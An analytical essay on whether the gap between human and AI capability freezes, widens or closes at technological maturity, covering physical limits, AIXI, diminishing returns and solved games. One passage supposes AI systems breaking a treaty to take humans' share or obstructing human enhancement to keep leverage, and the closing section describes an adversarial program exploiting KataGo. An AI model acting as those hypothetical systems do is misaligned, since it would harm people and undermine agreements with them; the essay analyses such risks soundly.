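# Whether the Gap Between Human and AI Capability Freezes, Widens or Closes at Technological Maturity

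## Technological maturity and the three possible paths

Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the limits set by physics and its available resources. A mature civilisation would have nearly every kind of computer, medicine, material and manufacturing method that can exist, and would gain little from further research. Nobody knows whether or when such a state will arrive. Philosophers and forecasters use the idea to reason about the far future without first predicting which inventions will come in which order.

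Humans and AI systems could be very unequal when they reach technological maturity. The capability gap, the ratio between what AI systems and humans achieve with the same resources, might have settled at a large figure by then and stay there. AI systems might also pull further ahead in practice, even with no new inventions, by gathering more matter and computing power. Or people might catch up by enhancing their brains or becoming uploads (minds run as computer emulations of particular people's brains). Any agreement for humans and AI systems to live together has to work whichever of these happens.

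### The completion conjecture

The main reason to expect technological maturity at all is an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that, provided research and development do not effectively cease, a civilisation will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Technology here means any useful information that people pass on through culture, so it includes double-entry bookkeeping as well as the tractor, and would also include ways of drafting and enforcing agreements.

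The argument is that detours do not matter in the long run. If funders neglect a promising line of research for a century, either somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts. A delay of some 170 years is very long in the history of computing but very short over the whole span of a civilisation, which is the period the conjecture covers.

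Bostrom allowed that the conjecture might be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would achieve it. A long series of feasible steps would not be hard in this sense, since it would only take time. The obstacle would have to be something like a vast, error-intolerant system that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Bostrom thought such barriers unlikely to hold humanity near its present condition, because they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. This is a good argument that development will probably go a long way, but it doesn't establish the stronger conjecture that development will go all the way on every front. The distinction matters for the gap between humans and AI because if, say, uploading ran into such a barrier and AI did not, AI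 systems could reach their ceiling while humans lacked one of their routes to equality.

The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, and Sandberg points out that a civilisation with finite time and matter must leave even some fairly simple ones unbuilt. With ten kinds of part, a chain of eighty parts allows 10^80 designs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sandberg finds this problem uninteresting because what counts is whether a civilisation can get a significant capability when somebody needs it. This seems right about most machines, but it is less reassuring about minds, where there may be too many possible designs to find the best one. A civilisation could then stop improving well short of the real limit and wrongly conclude that it had reached maturity.

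Reaching technological maturity also depends on research continuing. Bostrom argued that a decision to stop it for good would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. In a shorter version of *The Future of Humanity*, he added that when a country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. The exception would be what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and so no outside competitor. Sandberg's survey of attempted bans also suggests that stopping a technology is hard, since none of the bans was watertight. Treaties against blinding lasers and military weather modification have held up fairly well, while American export controls on encryption failed because code is so easy to move. The bans that worked best concerned technologies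 that few people wanted, or that needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure. On that pattern, giant computing centres would be easier to limit than better algorithms.

Suppose that the conjecture is true and research never stops. The size of the gap is still open, because the conjecture is about what a civilisation obtains and not about which of its members have it. Bostrom was explicit that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. People might have safe and powerful enhancement available and decline it, or AI systems might own most of the computers. (How far above human intelligence the physical limits lie is a further matter.)

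### Capability, resources and power

Capability, resources and power can change separately, though much talk about AI being "a thousand times more powerful" than people conflates them. Capability here means how well an agent achieves its goals with a given amount of resources. Resources are what the agent controls, such as energy, matter and hardware. Power is what the agent can bring about against opposition, and it depends on capability, resources and position. A mediocre general with a large army beats a brilliant one with a single company, unless that company holds the only mountain pass.

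A simple formula keeps the pieces apart:

power = q × R^m

Here q is what a unit of resources achieves in the agent's hands, R is the quantity of resources, and m is the returns to resources. If m is 1, doubling an agent's resources doubles its power. If m is 0.5, the agent needs four times the resources to double its power. The formula is an expository device, not a law that anyone has found in data. It has no term for position, and it assumes that m is the same for both sides. Dividing the power of AI systems by the power of humans gives the form that matters here:

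power ratio = (ratio of q) × (ratio of R)^m

The capability gap is the ratio between human and AI q. Computing hardware counts toward R, while a better algorithm for the same hardware raises q. This convention differs a little from ordinary speech, in which a mind that runs on a thousand times more chips is simply smarter, but it makes clear which differences technological maturity would end.

A q ratio of 100 to 1 means that AI systems achieve a hundred times as much as humans do with equal resources. To match them, humans would need 100^(1/m) times the AI systems' resources, which is 100 times if m is 1 and 10,000 times if m is 0.5. Steeply diminishing returns therefore have two opposite effects for the side with the weaker minds. They reduce the advantage the other side gets from having more resources, but they also mean that the weaker side needs far more resources to make up for its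 lower q.

### Freezing, widening and closing

The gap freezes if the ratios of q and R both stop changing. (The power ratio would also stay constant if humans gained in q exactly as fast as they fell behind in R, but nothing would keep the two rates equal.) Maturity is a reason to expect the ratio of q to settle, because each side's q levels off as it nears the limit for minds of its kind. There is no similar reason to expect the ratio of R to settle. Bostrom describes a possible future in which technology spreads outward from Earth as a sphere, at a significant fraction of the speed of light, so that more matter would keep coming under someone's control long after the last important invention.

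If AI's share of R keeps rising, the gap in power widens even though the capability gap in the strict sense has stopped changing. This can happen while humans grow richer in absolute terms. Shares are a misleading measure of the widening because a small change near 100% can be a large change in the ratio. An AI share of 90% is a ratio of 9 to 1, and a share of 99.9% is a ratio of 999 to 1. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% would be invisible on most charts, but it multiplies the resource ratio by ten and, with m at 0.5, the power ratio by about three.

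For the gap to close, the ratio of q has to go to 1 while R stays comparable. Both halves of that are necessary, as a worked example makes plain. Start with q at 100 to 1 and equal resources, so that the power ratio is 100. Let the resource ratio grow to 1,000 to 1 with m at 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, and the power ratio becomes about 3,200. Now suppose that people enhance or upload themselves until they reach parity, the state in which they match AI systems in capability per unit of resources. The factor of 100 disappears and the factor of 32 stays. Parity of minds is not parity of power. The figures are invented, and the outcome is sensitive to m:

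| Power ratio, AI to human | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q 100 to 1, equal resources | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q 100 to 1, resources 1,000 to 1 | about 560 | about 3,200 | 100,000 |
| q equal, resources 1,000 to 1 | about 5.6 | about 32 | 1,000 |

Before maturity, a side with fewer resources might make up the difference by inventing something. In the middle column, humans would need minds 32 times as effective as the AI systems' to catch up. At maturity, AI systems are already close to the limit, so humans cannot gain that advantage, and the remaining inequality lasts until resources change hands. People who reach parity while resources are still roughly equal are therefore in a much better position than people who reach the same parity later.

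### Where things stand in late 2026

AI capability shows no sign of having levelled off. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes on largely software tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

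These figures are not values of q. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons differ greatly between domains. The gap between these tasks and real work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times longer. The estimated pace of improvement on METR's own tasks is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

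A more basic problem with ratios is that an expression like "100 to 1" has a clear meaning in the formula, but there is no agreed way to measure it in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

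We can't predict the eventual ceiling from the present trend either. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that when such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data lead to very different end points. The 2026 figures show that the gap is changing quickly, but they provide almost no evidence about where it will stop.

### Why a moving gap might unsettle an agreement

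A shared arrangement is a treaty, constitution, property system or custom under which humans and AI systems live together. The terms each party will accept depend partly on its disagreement point, which is what it would end up with without an agreement. The disagreement point depends on power, so when the power ratio changes, a party may no longer accept terms that once suited everyone.

Suppose, roughly, that without a treaty each side would hold a share of everything in proportion to its power. At a power ratio of 100, humans could expect about 1%, so a treaty guaranteeing them 1% would leave the AI systems no worse off than having no treaty. If the ratio then gradually rises to 3,200, humans could expect only about 0.03% without the treaty, and the AI systems would gain nearly all of the humans' 1% by breaking the treaty, minus any losses from doing so. Humans who foresee this have reason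 to doubt the treaty when they sign it, and perhaps to press their claims early, while they still have leverage.

A shift in power towards humans also causes problems. If human minds catch up with AI minds and the power ratio falls from 3,200 to 32, humans' fallback rises to about 3%, and a settlement at 1% starts to look like a bad bargain they made when they were weak. AI systems that expected this would have a motive to obstruct human enhancement or to insist on terms that nobody could renegotiate.

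A moving gap would not necessarily break an arrangement. Tearing up a treaty may do a party more harm than good, and parties can write terms that adjust as circumstances change. But a gap that has stopped moving, even at a ratio very bad for humans, would remove one continuing reason to reopen the terms. How much the ratio then matters depends on what superior intelligence can win in a contest, and on how much a stronger party would lose by taking something from a weaker one that is determined to keep it.

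## How far above human intelligence the limits lie

If the capability gap freezes, its size will depend on where AI capability levels off. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy, matter and time can provide. The theory of computation limits what a machine can learn or decide, even with unlimited hardware. These limits leave a great deal of room above the human brain, but it is much harder to say how much of it would turn into higher q.

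### What physics allows

No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a machine the size of a brain could in principle pass messages from one side to the other about three million times faster than a brain does. Larger machines face longer delays. A message takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel round the surface to the opposite side of the Earth, and more than 16 minutes to cross a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit. A mind that large would have to work as many local minds that exchange messages slowly.

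Under Landauer's limit, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Cooling the computer reduces the energy needed for each erasure, but on a warm planet even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved. Reversible computing might use less energy because it avoids erasing information, and the limit applies only to erasure.

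Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which a given mass can process information. It equals c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius r and total energy E can hold at most 2πrE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, that is around 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

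*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, lists all four among the limits on superintelligence. Landauer's limit is the most useful for comparison with people, because Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound are so remote. A 1.4-kilogram computer at Bremermann's limit would process over 10^28 times as many bits a second as a 20-watt computer could erase at Landauer's limit.

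### What 20 watts could buy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, an ordinary, irreversible computer at 300 K could use that power for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's computing are usually given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (simple arithmetic) per second. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that each operation erases about ten bits. Taking in two 8-bit numbers and returning one loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. The ceiling for 20 watts is then about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

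The usual reference for the computing power needed to match the human brain is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18.

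| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOP/s | Times more at Landauer's limit on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 70 million |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 700,000 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 70,000 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, low end | 8.6 × 10^16 | about 8,000 |
| The same, high end | 6.2 × 10^18 | about 110 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people choose to count. The 8.6 × 10^16 figure is based on all 86 billion neurons firing at their physical maximum, about a thousand times a second. *More than MACs* (2025), a comparison of brains with AI chips, uses an average firing rate of 0.7 times a second. That difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of over a thousand. Estimates also rise by orders of magnitude if they include the processing in a neuron's branches or the slower chemical signals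 between cells.

The comparison is also loose for more basic reasons. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the exact timing of signals and a neuron's chemical surroundings can affect how the neuron behaves. That paper then adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, so it is not independent support for the figure. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would be enough with the right software, which may differ greatly from the minimum needed. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. Even if it did 700,000 times as many calculations as a brain, it would not necessarily be 700,000 times as good at anything people care about.

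Still, computers could beat the brain's energy efficiency without exotic physics. Chips today manage about 10^13 operations per joule, so 20 watts provides 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimated limit for the present type of chip of 5 × 10^15 operations per joule at very low precision, or about 3 × 10^14 at the 16-bit precision common in AI. At the 16-bit limit, 20 watts would provide 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, six times Carlsmith's figure. An estimate for the brain more than six times Carlsmith's would reverse this advantage, at least until engineers get beyond present chip designs.

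### The theoretical ceiling

More computing is only useful to a mind that knows what to do with it, and here the best-developed theory of a limit comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the DeepMind study's authors. Their measure of intelligence is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

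V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in a task. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

AIXI is the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score. Because the score is a weighted average across environments, other agents can still beat AIXI in particular ones. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about the world, and initially gives shorter programs higher probability. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, then picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward across the remaining hypotheses. It explores when doing so is likely to increase that reward, without a separate instruction to explore.

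Nobody can build AIXI, because it could never finish working out what its hypotheses predict. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A computer can approximate AIXI by trying only short programs and giving each a time limit, but the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. Even if a 20-watt machine at Landauer's limit could test one program with each operation, which is a very generous assumption, in a second it would test only the programs of up to about 68 bits, roughly the information in eight typed characters. A thousand times more compute would add ten bits. This is why Genewein and colleagues regard brute-force approximations as mainly of theoretical interest. Practical AI systems avoid most of the search by learning from data which possibilities are worth trying.

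The theory proves that a ceiling exists but can't be used to measure how far below it people are. Nobody can calculate a person's score. Scores are also bounded, because the original definition caps the reward from each task and the weights add up to at most 1. If people scored 0.5, no agent could score more than twice as much, even if it were far better at physics or diplomacy. Very simple tasks also get the most weight, though many of them have no bearing on human life.

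Forethought has published the only estimate of how much more efficient AI software could become. It put a human lifetime's learning at 10^24 FLOP and guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation is about equally useful in both, AI training could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching people. Forethought then added four to ten orders of magnitude for better data and better-than-brain algorithms, and settled on a total of about twelve. Only the added part lies above the human level, so the estimate implies that AI could learn between ten thousand and ten billion times as efficiently as a person does now. Some of that gain would come from better teaching material, which people could use too. The range is so wide because the inputs are mostly judgement.

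### Why a plateau near human level looks unlikely

Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They treat human-level AI (about the median person on most cognitive tasks) as a point on a long continuum, and list six advantages of digital minds that grow with compute.

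AI systems can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. With more hardware, they can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. They can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running. A copy of an AI system has both the original's program and everything the original has learned. Systems of the same design can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them. Faster computers help people too, but they help AI systems disproportionately, so the gap from these advantages is expected to widen as computing improves. At technological maturity, better technology would no longer widen the gap, which would stay at its largest.

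The study pairs this list with another, of things that no amount of intelligence gets around:

| Limit | What it rules out, even for an ideal machine |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light; unlimited computing from finite energy and matter |
| Real time | Rushing an experiment that nobody can simulate well, such as one on the weather, an organism or an economy |
| Physical manipulation | Building every arrangement of matter that logic allows, or building anything instantly |
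| Ignorance | Full prediction or control from incomplete and imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Quick exact answers to the worst cases of certain hard problems |
| Logic | Settling every mathematical question, or telling whether any given program will stop |

Most of these limits apply to people at least as much as to machines, so they don't suggest a ceiling near the human level. We can also infer little from them about which particular feats are possible. The paper doesn't predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, because a problem that is infeasible to solve exactly often has an approximate solution that takes little computation and is good enough.

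Their main argument against a plateau near human level is that a group of AI systems could become superhuman even if no single member was. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become three times more efficient. If individual systems stalled at the level of an ordinary person while this growth continued, within a few years a company could run millions of them at high speed and divide problems among them, as human organisations do.

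This is a strong argument about power but a weaker one about capability in the strict sense. A million human-level workers mostly amount to a large R, and if each used as many resources as a person does, q would still be 1. Copying raises q when it saves resources, for example by turning one trained surgeon into a thousand without repeating the medical education. The study also leaves open how well copies of one model would work together. Human groups benefit from members who know and notice different things, and large groups spend much of their effort on coordination.

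Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the study, proposes a reason why individual systems might stall. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. The study suggests that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, q might level off much closer to 1 than the physical limits suggest, at least until someone builds systems that learn concepts directly from the world.

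### The case for early diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up their regular doublings despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that a single step that can't be sped up can hold back a whole process. For example, speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm can never make it more than ten times faster. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

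Genewein and colleagues reply to evidence like that from drugs and chips by comparing how quickly human and AI research workforces can grow. Recruiting and training eighteen times as many human researchers took decades. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the same increase in AI researchers would take a little over a year. Experiments still need hardware and time, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms make them require less of both. Thorstad had already answered part of this by pointing out that the difficulty lies in the problems, so AI researchers will face it too. He is surely right about that, but he is arguing against the claim that intelligence will grow explosively, and he does not try to show that far greater intelligence is physically impossible. Slow growth can still lead to far greater intelligence,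 and the completion conjecture allows as much time as that growth needs.

Linear gains are also less discouraging than they sound, because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and AI capability has no agreed scale. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, for example, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so as a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

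The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, goes further than Thorstad by making a claim about the ceiling itself. In a post, he calls intelligence a ratio for converting experience into general understanding, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where beyond some point more polishing hardly matters. He thinks people are already near the bound and can get speed, memory and recall from computers and notebooks. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

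Towell accepts that people learn impressively well from little data, but denies that tools make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can relate only about seven of them at a time, and some patterns exist only in the whole set. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at once. The AI system AlphaFold succeeded at this problem after decades of human effort. Towell seems right to separate how little data a mind needs from how complicated a pattern it can grasp, which Chollet's ratio combines. Towell's other argument, from a theorem that no algorithm is best on all possible problems, is weaker because the theorem treats every possible problem as equally likely, and the real world is far more orderly.

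Evidence from 2026 counts against a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, observed that computers' advantage shrank as tasks became more open-ended, and suggested that people might already be close to the most that intelligence could achieve on complex problems. It gave software engineering as one example of a task where computers could not compete. Genewein and colleagues report in their revised text that AI systems have since proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and have moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These results show that people were not close to the limits of what intelligence can achieve in mathematics and programming. They do not refute the claim in Chollet's *Benchmarking Agentic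 Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation, because the systems behind them used far more data and computing than any person. AI might still need much more experience than people do to learn something new.

### Running out of ideas or running out of resources

AI progress could stop because nobody can find a better algorithm, or because the known improvements are too expensive. The two cases would look similar on a chart of capability, but their consequences would differ.

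When ideas run out, q stops rising, although more hardware would still make it possible to run more copies and let them deliberate longer. Researchers could mistake this plateau for maturity, but an unexpected discovery could restart progress even after a thousand years without one.

When resources run out, the plateau lasts until someone obtains more. Suppose that each equal step in capability needs ten times the compute. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude, and that production could grow by about five more using energy on Earth, or fourteen using all the Sun's output. That would allow 11 steps with Earth's energy and 20 with the Sun's. A civilisation could stay at the eleventh step for centuries, then resume climbing once it built solar collectors in space. A gap that froze because resources ran out could therefore start widening again without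 any new invention, and whoever controlled the new energy would decide whether that happened.

### A freeze at a large ratio

Suppose that AI capability stops at a thousand times the human level. New models would be no better than those released a decade earlier, and a larger research budget would make no difference. People might live very well, with excellent medicine and cheap goods, and still have no prospect of matching the machines unaided. The ratio would also vary by task, and could be enormous for mathematics but close to 1 for tasks that consist mostly of waiting.

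A medical project might take human researchers nine years of thinking and one year of watching patients. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in a little over three days and finish the project in a year and three days. One that thinks a million times faster would do the thinking in about five minutes and finish in a year. Both would be about ten times as fast as the human team, and a patient waiting for the cure would hardly notice the three-day difference between them. If the project were instead a mathematical proof that required nine years of human thinking and no waiting, the slower system would take three days and the faster one five minutes.

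## Solved games and the value of extra intelligence in a contest

Slow experiments are one reason a far better mind may gain only a little. Another is that some contests have a best way to play, which the weaker side can learn. A careful ten-year-old can draw every game of noughts and crosses, even against a machine with a thousand times the child's capability. In conflicts of this kind between humans and AI systems, the capability gap would hardly matter once people had learned to play well. Most conflicts are not like noughts and crosses, and game theory explains fairly exactly how they differ.

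### The minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Suppose a table A lists the first player's options as rows and the second player's as columns, with the first player's winnings in the cells. Each player chooses among the options at random, with probabilities x for the first player and y for the second, so the first player's average winnings are x·Ay. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem about such games in 1928, and *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) states it in this form:

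max over x of (min over y of x·Ay) = min over y of (max over x of x·Ay)

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x and picks the best reply. The right side is the least to which the second player can hold the first. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value, v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that gives away at most v on average.

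Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, and the optimal strategy is to pick each option with probability 1/3. An opponent who plays rock against it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third. The same goes for paper and scissors, and so for any mixture or pattern of the three. The opponent can know the strategy in advance, have all the world's computing power and understand human psychology perfectly, and will still only break even on average, because the only thing left to predict is the random draw.

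The guarantee covers average winnings, so an optimal player can still lose a particular round. The guaranteed value, v, may also be terrible. Someone who starts a chess game without a queen has an optimal strategy too, but it loses to good play. Optimal play also doesn't always make the most of an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, the random strategy breaks even, while a more observant player would switch to paper and win every round. Extra intelligence therefore helps against people who play badly, but it can't raise average winnings above v against people who play optimally.

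### Games that computers have solved

In chess and other games without chance or hidden information, optimal play needs no randomness. A player could in principle work backwards from every possible ending to find the best move in every earlier position, but the number of positions makes this difficult. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but no strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves that result using a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

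Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa did the same for Othello, which has about 10^28 possible positions. He identified a set of positions with 36 empty squares whose results together would settle the whole game, then solved them on a supercomputer with a modified version of the Othello program Edax. The resulting player looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest. It never loses, so even a superintelligence could at best draw against it.

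Several smaller games are completely or nearly solved. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a form of chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and a person can check the whole proof by hand. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a program that finds a perfect move in the game Collapsi in about 0.4 milliseconds. Working out the result of all 15.8 million possible deals took 92 minutes. Ordinary chess is solved only for endings with up to seven pieces, where endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play in every position. A full game starts with 32 pieces.

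Poker is a different kind of problem because its cards are hidden, so an optimal player must bluff at random. Programs usually learn to do this by playing against themselves and raising the probability of choices that would have done better. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) notes that such methods aim for strategies near a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. On average, a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand against it, so little that a lifetime of play would not reliably show that the strategy was imperfect.

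A draw with perfect play offers much less protection to people who play imperfectly. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for a board game that is a draw with perfect play. When the program can't force a win, it steers towards the drawn positions that are hardest for its opponent to hold. Once it has a path to one particularly awkward kind of ending, its opponents almost always make a mistake before reaching it and lose.

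### Correspondence chess

Nobody has solved chess, but correspondence players come closer to perfect play than anyone else. They can take days over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, databases and tablebases. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with a score of +12, or twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd in 2022 with +2, and he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

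Even +2 overstates the winner's advantage. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Edwards drew his other 14 games, and his second win came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games in satisfactory positions. Apart from those forfeits and the clerical error, the final had 120 games, of which only one was decisive, and Edwards didn't play in it. He had spent thousands of hours trying to win a game, but his only wins came from a forfeit and a clerical error.

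The next final went the same way. Uski (2023) reported that November, in a computer chess enthusiasts' discussion thread titled *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. A month later there were nine wins, apparently by default, because a competitor, Aleksandr Dronov, had died. Dronov had won the 29th championship with three wins and thirteen draws, according to the table in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

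The Elo scale makes these results easier to compare. A player who scores a share s of the possible points, counting a draw as half a point, has an implied rating lead of 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)).

| Final | Winner | Net wins | Score in 16 games | Implied lead over the average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | Berliner | +12 | 14 | about 340 points |
| 29th | Dronov | +3 | 9.5 | about 66 points |
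| 32nd | Edwards | +2 | 9 | about 44 points |

If 98% of games end in draws and the stronger side wins all the rest, it scores 0.02 + 0.98/2 = 0.51, a lead of about 7 Elo points. Making the stronger side smarter increases this lead only if it reduces the share of draws.

The draws in these finals don't show that the same players could hold a draw against a far stronger opponent, because the players had similar engines and evenly matched players tend to draw anyway. When Edwards ran his own old correspondence games through modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. A future engine might reveal serious errors in the games of the 32nd final too. The minichess proof also turned up positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, evaluates incorrectly as to who is ahead.

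The longer trend is better evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play. Three-quarters of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, were decisive, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. When engines play each other, decisive games have nearly vanished. If chess is a draw, we would expect fewer decisive games as both players approach perfection, though the trend doesn't show how close they have come.

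### When surplus intelligence loses its value

Extra intelligence stops being an advantage in a two-sided contest when the rules are fixed, the weaker side does not start from a lost position, and the weaker side can play almost optimally. If any of these conditions fails, the more intelligent side may benefit from its extra intelligence.

Odds games test how much a head start helps the weaker player. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one and drew three. A perfect player in Nakamura's place might well have won some of those games, so even a favourable position doesn't guarantee a fallible player a win. But with an extra queen and an ordinary engine to consult, Nakamura could have expected to beat any opponent, however intelligent. The bigger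 the weaker side's head start, the more mistakes it can make without losing. Organisers of engine tournaments leave one side less room for mistakes by starting games from risky, unbalanced openings, because otherwise the engines would draw too often.

Very strong play is not necessarily close to optimal. KataGo, a Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat it in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The attacker was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Human players learned the method and beat KataGo with it too. So a weaker party may find ways to exploit a much stronger one. People who rely on an AI system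 to defend them will be exposed to its weaknesses, and its record against normal opponents does not show that nobody can exploit it.

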